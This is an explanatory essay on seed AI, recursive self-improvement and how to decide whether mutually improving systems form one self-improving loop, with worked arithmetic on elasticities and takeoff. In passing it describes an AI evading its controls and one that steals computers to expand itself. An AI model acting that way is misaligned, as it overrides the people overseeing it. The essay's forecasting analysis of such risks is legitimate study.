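# Seed AI and loops of mutual improvement: how to tell whether systems that improve each other form one self-improving whole

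## Seed AI, intelligence amplification and the question of what improves what

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence built to understand and redesign itself, so that each version is better than the last at designing the next. It would go through recursive self-improvement, in which improvements raise the ability to make further improvements. The main alternative is intelligence amplification, whose proponents want to raise the effective intelligence of people, usually with tools, instead of building a separate intelligence. Both ideas date from the first decades of computing and start from the observation that people use intelligence to make better machines.

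Actual AI development is a mixture of the two. In 2026 AI companies use AI models for coding and research, people still do part of the work, and all of it depends on chips and money from elsewhere. A better model helps the researchers, who build a better model. The model and the researchers are linked improvers, meaning two or more parts that each make at least one other part better, so that gains can return to where they began. AI forecasters have to decide whether such a collection is one self-improving thing or several products that happen to be getting better at the same time.

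### Good's argument and the step he left out

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the classic argument several times. In the earliest version, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby for many times the money, and then one with that of a baby Newton for a little more. People would then educate this last machine, teach it how it works, and ask it for a larger and far more economical design. He guessed that this would happen by 1978.

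The version everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It begins with a definition: an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So the ultraintelligent machine is a better designer of machines than any person, and can design machines better than those people design. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. (He added a condition that quotations often drop, though Santa Clara University prints it: the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it.)

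The early steps of Good's argument hold up well. If people managed to design the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer could presumably improve on it at least a little. But the improvements might shrink with each generation. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent better again, and the gain keeps halving. Every generation improves on its parent, as Good said, but even an infinite line of successors would end up only about 21 per cent better than the first machine, which is too little to call an explosion.

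Good left out diminishing returns, the tendency of each further improvement to take more effort than the last. A programmer might halve a program's running time in a day and then need a month to halve it again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this problem central to the subject. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the missing premise, the "proportionality thesis" that, within some class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. The explosion follows if that premise holds, but without it Good's argument equally supports improvement that peters out.

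To show why the premise matters, Yudkowsky described the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. While k was below one, the neutron count rose each time the physicists pulled the control rod out a little, then levelled off. At k = 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes. It took that long only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said he did not mean this as an argument by analogy, which is sensible, since uranium cannot look for ways around its controls as an AI might. But the example does separate how much comes back from each round of a feedback loop from how long a round takes, two quantities that are easy to confuse.

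He then set out what people would have to believe for each value of k. Suppose a machine gets only logarithmic returns, so that each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the computing by the same factor. A million units of work then produce a gain of about 13.8 (using natural logarithms), and putting that gain back to work raises it by roughly one part in a million. Reinvestment adds almost nothing, so k is far below one. If AIs instead join the economy as additional clever workers among billions, growth speeds up gradually, as it would with k just above one. Yudkowsky cites the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. For k well above one, he imagined an AI that rewrites its own software and buys or steals more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

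These scenarios describe a takeoff or its absence. A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, described by its speed and by how many actors share in it. If one laboratory made that transition in a month while its rivals stood still, the takeoff would be fast and concentrated. Good's argument doesn't establish how fast or how concentrated a takeoff would be, and Good was less sure than his "unquestionably" suggests. In 1962 he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving people with machines that were merely "fantastically useful" for looking things up, though he thought this unlikely. He also suggested that specially bred human geniuses might make the breakthrough. Under this odd proposal, people would improve machines that could not improve themselves.

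### Seed AI

Good said little about what a machine would need to improve itself, but Yudkowsky (1999) addressed the question. In a mailing-list message of November 1999, he said he had invented the term "seed AI" and briefly defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. In his description, the AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes able to build new infrastructure quickly.

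*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives a fuller account. Most of the paper is about the general intelligence a seed AI would need before it could start. The last part turns to seed AI itself and sets out, in stages, what the program would have to understand about its own workings. The lowest stage is an optimizing compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions and makes them run faster. It can change the code without changing the method the code carries out, and it understands nothing. A somewhat better program would understand what a piece of code is for, so it would see that two quite different ways of storing a list serve the same purpose. A still better program could connect a simple measure of useful thinking, such as how quickly the right concept comes up, to the particular algorithm responsible. It could invent and test new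 algorithms, though they might all be worse than the old ones.

At the highest level, the AI has an idea of what intelligence is and can trace that idea through its own observed thinking down to its source code and stored data. Only at this level could it devise a new mental process and fit it into the whole system. Yudkowsky noted that even then, its inventions might not be improvements.

This list is demanding, and it reflects a time when people expected to write an AI's mind by hand. The language models of the 2020s were trained instead, so no programmer wrote their billions of numerical weights. A model can help write its successor's training code without being able to trace its own intelligence down to its weights. So the staircase is a poor guide to when AI starts contributing to AI research, but it is more useful for distinguishing between speeding up a fixed design and changing the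 design.

Yudkowsky drew a related distinction between learning and redesign. He divided any process of improvement into an improver and the content it works on. In the growth of human culture, the improver is the human brain and the content is knowledge. Knowledge accumulates faster and faster, because knowing some things makes it easier to find out others, but the brain has stayed about the same for fifty thousand years. Yudkowsky called a process like this weakly self-improving. His other example was evolution, in which the genes grew richer but the process of selection did not improve. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving, because changes to the content would make the improver itself more intelligent. In a message of February 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) equated weak self-improvement with learning and said that strong self-improvement goes beyond it.

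Yudkowsky argued that, because of this distinction, we can't infer the natural pace of a self-improving process from the roughly exponential growth of human knowledge. A seed AI starts with very little intelligence, so its progress might be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

Yudkowsky thought a seed AI could start improving itself before it was as intelligent as a person. He again cited the compiler, which is far less intelligent than a programmer but does most of the fine-tuning of machine instructions because it is fast and does not get bored. An AI with the same advantages and a little more understanding could do the same for larger pieces of design. He also proposed giving the AI something like a sense organ for code, and compared human programmers, who lack one, to painters without a visual cortex. An AI with this sense might program better than people while remaining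 well below them at most other things.

Yudkowsky stressed, however, that some intelligence has to be there first. He wrote that recursive self-improvement is "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to ...". He expected the human programmers to do nearly all the improving for a long time. The AI would take over a few small components, then a significant share of the work, and later make the same kind of improvements as the programmers, but fewer of them. Whenever the AI improved a component, it would become part of the cause of that component, so any later improvement to the AI might lead to a further improvement in the component. But he warned that this further improvement need not lead to another. The effect is weak if the AI has rebuilt only a few small parts of itself.

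Those stages can be read as describing two linked improvers, programmers who improve a program and a program that does more and more of the programmers' work. Yudkowsky treated the programmers as scaffolding outside the system, and was interested in the point at which the program could continue to progress without them. That boundary is right for thinking about a machine left to itself, but much less obviously right for the years in which people and programs do the work together.

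### Intelligence amplification

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) observed in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* that no one scores above 200 on intelligence tests, and that society's problems were getting too hard for people below that limit. He compared this with the position of the Romans, who could think of nothing better for heavy work than stronger slaves. Engines later solved that problem. A modern workman has a thousand horsepower at hand, while his own muscles supply about a tenth of one. Ashby reckoned that amplifying thought by the same ratio would give a person an IQ of a million.

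Thought has no obvious unit like horsepower, so Ashby had to choose a quantity to amplify. He chose selection. He argued that producing candidate answers is easy, since a child doodling symbols, or molecules colliding in the air, will sooner or later spell out any equation. The hard part is picking the right one. Ashby proposed selecting in two stages, so that a small selection steers a much larger one. This was his answer to the objection that a machine can only select what its designer built it to select. In his example, he needs a plumber and chooses between Brown and Green, the only two he knows. That is a choice of one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no decision. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits.

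The answer is elegant, but it requires somebody to have compiled the directory. Where no directory exists, Ashby's basic design couples the problem to a machine that keeps making random changes and stops only when the result meets the designer's conditions. This works in principle, but by his count a single 13-symbol equation takes 73 binary symbols to write down, and a machine testing a billion sequences a second would need about 300,000 years to go through every sequence of that length. Ashby went on to discuss ways of shortening such searches. The amplification is real, and its size depends almost entirely on how good the second selector is.

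Ashby's amplifier is a machine that outperforms its designer but leaves him unchanged. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the American engineer Douglas Engelbart instead proposed improving a system made up of a trained person and his artifacts, language and methods. He at first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplifier" because he had no plan to make anyone's brain better. He accepted it after deciding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system, not to the person or the computer alone.

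Engelbart's example was an imaginary writing machine, something like a word processor, that could copy passages from old drafts with a stylus. Speeding up this one task changes the rest of the writer's work. A writer who can rearrange a draft easily will start with looser drafts, and can then keep track of more complicated trains of thought. That makes it worth keeping special files, which make still more elaborate working methods practical. Engelbart also tried the reverse, tying a pencil to a brick and timing people's handwriting. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and tired quickly. This small test is thin evidence for his speculation about how a civilization with only brick-pencils would have developed. But it is decent evidence that a person's performance depends on the tool as well as on the person, and it supports his advice to study the combination as "an interacting whole".

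### The smallest case

Two systems can depend on each other without improving each other. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) compared the partnership he hoped for between people and computers to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larvae can eat only inside the fig, so each would die out without the other. But nothing in this arrangement makes each generation of insects better at pollinating than the last.

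In the simplest arrangement that does involve improvement, there are two programs, A and B, and each can edit the other's code but has no access to its own. A makes B a slightly better programmer. B then makes a change to A that it could not have made before, and A returns to work on B. After some rounds both programs are better, though neither has altered its own code. An inspector who examined either program by itself would find no self-improvement.

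The inspector has missed a feedback loop, a chain of causes in which a change in one part comes back to affect that same part. For example, when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up the sound from the loudspeaker, which plays it back louder, and the microphone picks it up again. A and B form such a loop even though each only ever works on something other than itself.

Yudkowsky's test gives different answers for A alone and for the pair, though the programs are the same. For A alone, B is an outside improver working on content that never improves itself. For the pair, the content and the improver are the same thing, which is the mark of strong self-improvement. Good made a similar point in 1962 when he remarked that, if machines communicated closely enough, their number would become "a matter of definition". That may be true for counting machines, but in forecasting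 the choice of definition changes the numbers.

To work out how much two systems improve each other, one needs to measure how strongly each affects the other. Economists use elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. If chips that are one per cent faster make a training run finish half a per cent sooner, the elasticity is 0.5. Suppose, with invented figures, that a one per cent improvement in system A raises system B by 2 per cent, and a one per cent improvement in B raises A by 0.4 per cent. A human programmer improves A by one per cent and then leaves. B gains 2 per cent, which gives A another 0.8. That gives B another 1.6, and A another 0.64. Each gain in A is a fifth smaller than the one before, and A ends up about 5 per cent better in total.

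A forecaster who studied A with B frozen would predict a gain of 1 per cent, a fifth of the actual gain. One who looked only at A's effect on B would see a 2 per cent gain in B for every 1 per cent gain in A, and might wrongly predict an explosion. If the weaker link is raised from 0.4 to 0.6, however, A's successive gains become 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on, and in this arithmetic they grow without limit. The stronger link is the same in both cases, so a forecaster can tell them apart only by following the gain around the whole loop.

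A more common mistake is to study only A and assume B will keep improving at its past yearly rate. This works as long as A also keeps its old pace. B will run ahead of its trend if A speeds up and fall behind it if A's funding is cut, and the forecaster won't see why in either case. Studying the pair has a different risk, which is that B might have improved just as fast without A, so that the analyst is describing a system with little or no real loop. When the return link is close to zero, studying A alone is sound and takes much less work.

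Ashby's paper also points out that when two systems act on each other, the whole can come to rest only in a state where each part is at rest, so either part can keep the other from stopping. Suppose A can find nothing more to improve in B. B may still find something to improve in A, and A may then find improvements to B that it had missed. A plateau in one part is therefore weak evidence that the pair has finished improving.

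The pair can also stall because of a bottleneck outside both programs. A bottleneck is an input that the loop does not improve and that limits the gain from the inputs it does improve. If one person must spend a week testing each edit, A and B can complete only one edit a week, however capable they become.

Real cases have more than two parts, and their elasticities aren't known in advance, but the order of work still follows from the small case. The analyst first draws the boundary and maps the links inside it, then separates the loops that matter from ordinary useful tools. The next steps are to calculate whether gains grow or fade as they pass around a loop, and to check the method against loops that people have already built. The analyst then turns to measurements from a frontier laboratory and looks for bottlenecks, delays and ceilings. Claims about takeoff come last because they depend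 on all the earlier steps.

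## Choosing the boundary and mapping the links

With programs A and B, the analyst could study only one program or the pair. An actual AI company offers many more choices. Its models help its researchers write code, the researchers train new models, customers pay to use them, and the money buys chips that other companies make. The analyst has to draw a system boundary, which separates what the analysis lets the loop change from what it takes as given. Chip supply inside the boundary can grow faster because the AI got better, while chip supply outside it follows a path the analyst sets in advance, such as doubling every year, whatever the AI does.

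### From one program to the whole economy

The narrowest boundary goes around a single program that edits itself, like Yudkowsky's seed AI. An observer can easily check for improvement by comparing the program before and after, and if nobody else has touched the code, the improvement came from inside. This boundary is useful because researchers have built programs that rewrite parts of their own code. But it fits most AI development badly, because developers usually train another model and retire the old one instead of letting a language model rework its own weights. Someone who studied only the old model would see no improvement.

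Drawing the boundary around a model and its successors gives the analyst plenty of data, because companies release models one at a time and outside testers score them. It also fits how Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and creates a better one, which creates a better one still. But if a successor is twice as good, part of the gain may come from a larger order of chips or from a clever researcher. With only models inside the boundary, the analyst has nowhere to record either and may credit the old model with the whole gain.

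The next candidate is the laboratory, with its researchers, computers and tests. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues for this boundary because AI agents now do some of the work of building future AI systems, alongside people and inside organizations. A laboratory also has one management and one budget, and it keeps records, so somebody could in principle measure how much faster its work goes with better models. But laboratories constantly learn from each other. Staff change jobs, researchers read rivals' papers, and an idea that leaves one company may come back improved by another. An analyst who draws the boundary around a single laboratory has to treat these returning improvements as chance events from outside.

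Widening the boundary to include the AI industry and its chip suppliers brings the borrowed ideas and better chips inside it. But it also mixes parts that change in weeks with parts that change over years. An industry total also doesn't show who is ahead, which matters for judging how concentrated a takeoff would be.

Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* gives a reason to draw the boundary around the whole economy. An AI might improve itself by working on its own software or by earning money to buy hardware. If trading improves it faster, its progress depends on progress in the wider economy. In Hoffman's simplest model, software and hardware matter equally, and the AI does best by devoting exactly half its effort to earning money, whatever the price of hardware, as long as that price stays fixed. If hardware mattered three times as much as software,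 the share would be three quarters. This toy model assumes that the AI can turn effort into money at a constant rate, but it shows how an AI free to work on itself might sensibly devote much of its effort to earning money instead.

A boundary this wide includes so much that a forecast of the AI loop becomes a forecast of the whole economy, and AI's part in it is hard to make out. An analyst can account for money with a narrower boundary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that output in its model can represent either a country's GDP or the revenue of one AI firm. A firm whose better models bring in more revenue can buy more chips, even if the rest of the economy hardly changes.

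### One laboratory, several definitions

People who disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement often agree on the facts but draw the system's boundary in different places. Imagine a laboratory where AI agents write nearly all the code and run the experiments, while people choose the questions and decide which results to trust. Each year's models are better than the previous year's. Is the laboratory recursively improving itself?

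The imaginary laboratory isn't self-improving if the term means full automation, with no need for people to intervene, which is how the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 explains it. The institute calls the growing delegation of research to AI "AI R&D automation", and says that people currently still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, much as they do in the laboratory. The press uses the strict sense too. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, told Axios readers that the term means a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. On this view, the people are outside the system, and self-improvement begins only when the system no longer needs their help.

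The philosopher Toby Ord would say yes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he uses the term "very inclusively", for anything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. He counts an AI that edits its own files, an AI that builds an entirely new system, and loops whose gains soon fade. The imaginary laboratory qualifies easily, and would have qualified years earlier, when its AI did little more than help write code.

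Burtsev puts the people inside the boundary and defines operational closure as the share of the AI's potential contribution that reaches the next model. Suppose AI agents at one laboratory propose a hundred equally useful changes a month, and human reviewers get sixty of them into the next model. A second laboratory has no reviewers, and its agents propose a hundred similar changes, but ninety break something and never reach the next model. The second laboratory is more autonomous, but the first has far higher closure, so measuring only how much of the work people still do would rank the two in the wrong order.

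Cunningham and colleagues largely give up on the term because researchers use it inconsistently. They prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate rises without any growth in inputs from outside the boundary. They distinguish this from the point at which AI could do the research as well as people at the same cost. Reaching that point wouldn't guarantee acceleration, since ideas might get harder to find faster than the AI got better at finding them. It wouldn't even guarantee automation, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people in their jobs.

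This is a better question for a forecaster, but it still requires choosing a boundary. Suppose a company doubles its computing every year with money from selling its models, and its progress speeds up as a result. If computing is outside the boundary, the acceleration depends on a growing outside input and isn't self-sustaining. If sales and chip purchases are inside, it may be self-sustaining. The newer term's advantage is that anyone who uses it has to say which inputs they are holding fixed.

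The older definitions are still useful for some purposes. The AI Security Institute notes that the less people do in each round, the more each generation of AI shapes the next. That matters for human control even if the loop is slow, so a regulator may have good reason to care about full automation. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organization, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. For forecasting speed, however, people matter only through what they add and how much they slow the loop.

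In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. He points out that a swarm of AI agents usually consists of many copies of one model with the same training, and he expects a closed loop of such copies to converge on the same ideas. He argues that the loop needs some signal of what counts as better, and something able to change that signal. This is useful for listing the parts of a system, even for an analyst who doesn't share his pessimism. In the imaginary laboratory, the people who decide which results to trust may be few and may write no code. If an analyst leaves them out, the remaining parts can produce changes but cannot determine which of them are improvements.

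### Improvement by the system and improvement to it

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the work a system does on itself from the work others do on it. He defined the crossover as the point beyond which further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions", as quoted in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book.

Hoffman restates the underlying model, in which the speed of improvement depends on the effort going into the system divided by how hard the system is to improve, which Bostrom called its recalcitrance. The effort comes partly from the human team and partly from the system. Suppose, with invented figures, that the team supplies 100 units of effort and the system 5. Doubling the system's ability raises the total from 105 to 110, or about 5 per cent. If the team later still supplies 100 but the system supplies 400, doubling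 its ability raises the total from 500 to 900, or 80 per cent. The percentage increase in total effort is about 16 times as large for the same proportional gain in the AI, which is why Bostrom cared about the crossover.

Progress need not accelerate from then on. If the system gets harder to improve in exact proportion to its intelligence, Hoffman's version gives the same gain every year, even when the system does all the work.

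The date of the crossover also depends on the boundary. It may be years away for a single model, but a laboratory, if we count its researchers as part of it, has arguably passed it already, since its own staff have done most of the work of improving its models from the beginning. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about a company could therefore date its crossover a decade apart because they draw the boundary differently.

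A harder problem is that the two kinds of work may be impossible to separate. If a researcher and an AI each supply something the other needs, removing either one stops the project, so either could be credited with the whole result. Engelbart credited the combination. AI tools also make the human team more productive, and if the analyst credits that gain to the team, the crossover moves further away as the AI becomes more useful. Bostrom's split works well for a machine working alone on its own code, but when people and machines work together, it is safer to estimate how much a slightly better model would speed up the whole team.

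### What belongs inside

None of these authors gives a procedure for choosing a boundary. The following three rules are a practical suggestion, and they apply to one part at a time. Put the part inside if:

1. a path leads out from it to the other parts and back to it again;
2. the return arrives within the period of the forecast;
3. holding the part fixed would change the growth law.

Something belongs inside the boundary only if a path of improvement runs from it to the rest of the system and back. Good coffee may help researchers think, but it belongs outside because better AI doesn't improve the coffee. A tax adviser's software may improve with every new AI model, but it also belongs outside because it contributes nothing to the next model.

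The forecast period matters because some returns take a long time to arrive. If AI helps engineers design a better chip factory, the factory might still take years to build. A forecast for next year can therefore assume, with little error, that chip supply follows its existing trend, but a fifteen-year forecast has to include AI's effect on that supply. Ord calls the time to go round a feedback loop its generation time, and a forecast shorter than one generation will not include the loop's effect.

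The growth law is the pattern of growth, such as a steady percentage every year or a percentage that keeps rising, as distinct from its pace. In Burtsev's basic model, extra money, researchers or computing speed up progress without changing whether small gains grow or die away in later rounds. For example, a one-off gift that doubles a laboratory's staff speeds up its work but leaves the pattern the same, so the donor can stay outside the boundary. But if each better model brings in revenue that pays for more staff, who build a better model, holding staff numbers fixed in the calculation might turn rising growth into fading growth. Staff numbers therefore belong inside the boundary.

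This last rule requires an estimate of the links, which the analyst won't have at the start. It is therefore practical to draw a wide boundary first, make a rough calculation, and then remove the parts that turn out not to matter.

Ignoring the rules can lead to two opposite mistakes. One is to draw the boundary so wide that everything counts as self-improving, which makes the term useless for forecasting AI. People use steel tools to make steel and computers to design computers, and Robin Hanson has described a network of tools that help make other tools. Cunningham and colleagues object to the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement because nearly every technology in human history would fit it.

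If the boundary is too narrow, the analyst misses a loop that exists. Burtsev shows that an ecosystem of laboratories can amplify its own improvements even though no laboratory in it does so alone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each unit of improvement at one of two laboratories leads in the next round to 0.6 units there and 0.5 at the other, after allowing for research getting harder. An analyst who studies only one laboratory, starting with one unit, sees gains of 0.6, then 0.36, then 0.22, shrinking toward zero. Across both laboratories, the same starting unit leads to 1.1 units after one round, 1.21 after two and 1.33 after three. Separate studies would correctly find a fading loop at each laboratory, but adding up their findings would give the wrong forecast for the industry.

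How often this happens depends on how much laboratories learn from each other. If they all kept their methods secret, the 0.5 would fall towards zero.

### A map of a frontier laboratory

After deciding which parts belong inside the boundary, the analyst has to identify which parts affect which others. Cunningham and colleagues use a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each arrow runs from an input to something it helps produce. The strength of an arrow is an elasticity, and the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities around it.

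The map separates stocks from flows. A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, like the water in a bath. A flow is the rate at which a stock changes, like how fast the tap fills the bath. People talking about AI progress often confuse the two, partly because "better algorithms" can mean either the methods a company has or the new ones it is finding.

The main stock in a laboratory is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls. By one simple measure, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If every researcher stopped working, the laboratory would keep its efficiency, but the flow of new improvements would stop.

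Several arrows lead into that flow. Research staff and AI models both produce improvements, and how much the models contribute depends on their capabilities. Both need computing power for experiments, and the models also need computing power to run. The existing stock of algorithms may speed up the flow, because old ideas suggest new ones, or slow it, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

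The improvements add to the stock of algorithms, which, together with training data and training compute, determines how capable the next models are. Capability in turn affects the flow of new improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call this cycle the core feedback loop. The shorter loop, in which existing algorithms directly affect the discovery of new ones, would exist even if AI did no research, and most technologies have a similar one.

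The map also includes financial links. More capable models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data that make the next models more capable. This loop can continue without new algorithms, because a company that had stopped discovering anything could still spend its sales revenue on bigger training runs.

Confusing a stock with a flow can make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose a laboratory's efficiency triples every year, and a new AI assistant then doubles the speed of its research. Efficiency is the stock, and it doesn't change on the day the assistant arrives. The assistant doubles the flow, which is the rate at which efficiency grows. At steady percentage growth, efficiency will then rise ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. An analyst who wrongly applied the doubling to the stock would predict an immediate doubling followed by growth at the old pace, for a total increase of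 sixfold after one year and 18-fold after two.

On this map, arrows lead out from research staff but none lead in, because the basic model takes their number as given. Burtsev puts the same people inside his system. The two treatments are compatible, because the link from AI capability to new improvements already includes any increase in each researcher's productivity due to the AI. Only the number of researchers comes from outside. If the company uses revenue from its models to hire more researchers, the analyst should add an arrow from revenue to staff, and their number then belongs inside the system too.

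### Software, chips and factories

The laboratory map treats chips as something to buy, but an analyst making a longer forecast needs to know where they come from. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill divide the production of better AI into three loops.

In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and anything else that isn't computing hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over semiconductor companies' research and design, so that existing factories make better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories and their whole supply chain, including the mining of raw materials. Each loop produces better AI, which then continues the same work. The table gives the main delay Forethought identifies in each loop and its rough estimate of the chance that the loop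 would keep accelerating without help from the others. The estimate applies once AI does all the work, and it leaves out human obstacles such as regulation.

| Loop | Work that AI would take over | Main delay | Chance of accelerating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | About 50 per cent |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Many months to fit new technology into factories and print the chips | About 65 per cent |
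| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80 per cent |

Forethought expects AI to take over the work in the order shown in the table. Software needs no physical work, and AI companies can collect data on their own researchers. Much of the skill in chip design passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and testing a new design requires making something physical. Factories need capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI. Earlier loops would normally keep running as later ones started.

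Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and about 90 per cent when chip production is included. So even a proof that software improvements must eventually stop would not rule out AI progress accelerating through better chips or more factories.

Forethought calls the percentages very rough. The estimate for chip technology draws on a long record in which each doubling of research inputs came with about five doublings of computing per dollar, though AI would supply only the thinking part of those inputs. The estimate for factories relies more on an argument that twice as many robots could build twice as many robots, and that any improvement in their design would then make steady growth accelerate. This is plausible if there are enough raw materials, but nobody has run such an industry.

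The delays are a firmer guide to where to draw the boundary. If the software loop has a lag of three months, improvements could go round it about four times in a year. In that time they might go round the chip-technology loop once, and they wouldn't get round the production loop. A one-year forecast can therefore include only the software loop and take chip supply as given, while a twenty-year forecast should include all three loops. The lags could shorten as AI improves, so an analyst who expects very fast progress has to include the slower loops even in shorter forecasts.

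### Abilities that lead nowhere

The map so far shows "capability" as a single point, but a model can improve much more at some things than at others, and only some of those improvements help to build the next model. Cunningham and colleagues split capability into a narrow part, useful for improving algorithms, and a broad part, useful in the rest of the economy. An arrow runs from the narrow part back to new algorithms. The broad part dangles, as they put it, because arrows lead to it from better algorithms but none lead back.

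Suppose AI becomes extremely good at cutting the cost of training runs and only slightly better at organizing a hospital. The laboratory's algorithms could improve faster and faster while patients noticed very little. Whether broad abilities also improved faster would depend on how much of each algorithmic gain carried over to them, and on whether that share was rising or falling. Cunningham and colleagues admit that their clean division is a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration might also include other tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as much of mathematics and programming.

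The split may have to fall within research itself. Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents tackled questions from machine-learning papers that had been submitted to a conference but not yet published. The agents had to design the experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the papers' human authors graded the work. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at responding to feedback and at abandoning approaches that had obviously failed. If that is right, an AI could become far better at writing experimental code without becoming much better at research, and an analyst who used coding scores to measure the narrow part would overestimate the loop's strength.

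This is reasonable evidence about those agents working unattended, but weaker evidence about later models or a laboratory. In a laboratory, people can choose the questions and stop failing work, leaving the AI to do what it does well. The same coding ability may therefore produce strong feedback if the system includes those people, but hardly any if it doesn't.

An AI's broad abilities can also be part of the loop if the analyst draws the boundary widely enough. On a map of software alone, skill at drafting contracts has no link back to the AI's own improvement. If the analyst also includes the company's revenue and chip purchases, there is a link, because law firms that pay for the skill help fund the next training run.

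## Telling a strong loop from an ordinary tool

A map of links can show loops, where a path leads from a part back to itself, but most loops have very little effect. Better keyboards help programmers write software, and some of that software helps engineers design keyboards, yet nobody expects this loop to cause explosive improvement. In a series of blog posts in November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated what separates loops like this from one that could transform the world. The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" means a very fast takeoff.

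### Tools that aid one another

In a post called "Fund UberTool?", Hanson said that one type of tool aids another if people use the first when they improve the second. These relations form an aiding graph, which can contain cycles, as when A aids B, B aids C, C aids D and D aids A. If the cycles are short and the aid is strong, a set of tools may improve together very quickly, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. He thought such storms usually run out soon, and that at most three in history had been big and lasting enough to change the world's economic growth rate substantially.

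He then asked his readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists considering UberTool Corp. The company has found a set of tools that aid one another and wants millions in funding to push them through such a storm. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance.

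Hanson's graph is much like the map of a laboratory in the previous section. It shows how common cycles are, so finding one is weak evidence that anything dramatic will follow. He gives less support for his claim that storms run out. The post describes none of the storms that failed, so a reader can't tell how many there were or whether they had anything in common with a machine that redesigns itself.

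### Engelbart's team

The next day Hanson offered a real candidate for UberTool. Douglas Engelbart wanted his team to build computer tools, use them to build better ones, and so on. The research program he recommended in 1962 had what he called a "basic regenerative feature", and he expected any one improvement to set off a chain of others. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he considered this bootstrapping strategy his most important achievement. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, years before most of them used any of it.

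Few if any teams have had a better head start than Engelbart's, but it didn't pull away from the rest of the world. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson observed that its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. He argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better if UberTool was implausible for that reason.

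Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's plan was "insufficiently recursive". Suppose Engelbart expected easy cutting and pasting to make a writer 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the mental work of writing goes into dealing with the typewriter. The real gain would then be 2 per cent. The rest of the work is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which happens in parts of the brain that a word processor doesn't improve. Similarly, when people invented computer tools, Engelbart's software could speed up their typing, but it didn't improve their brains or add more inventors like Engelbart.

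Yudkowsky also pointed out how little of its own technology such a team produces. If it creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses, and buys in the rest as chips, electricity and other people's software, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by only half a per cent. (Whether a team could keep its gains to itself is a separate matter, and bears mostly on takeoff.)

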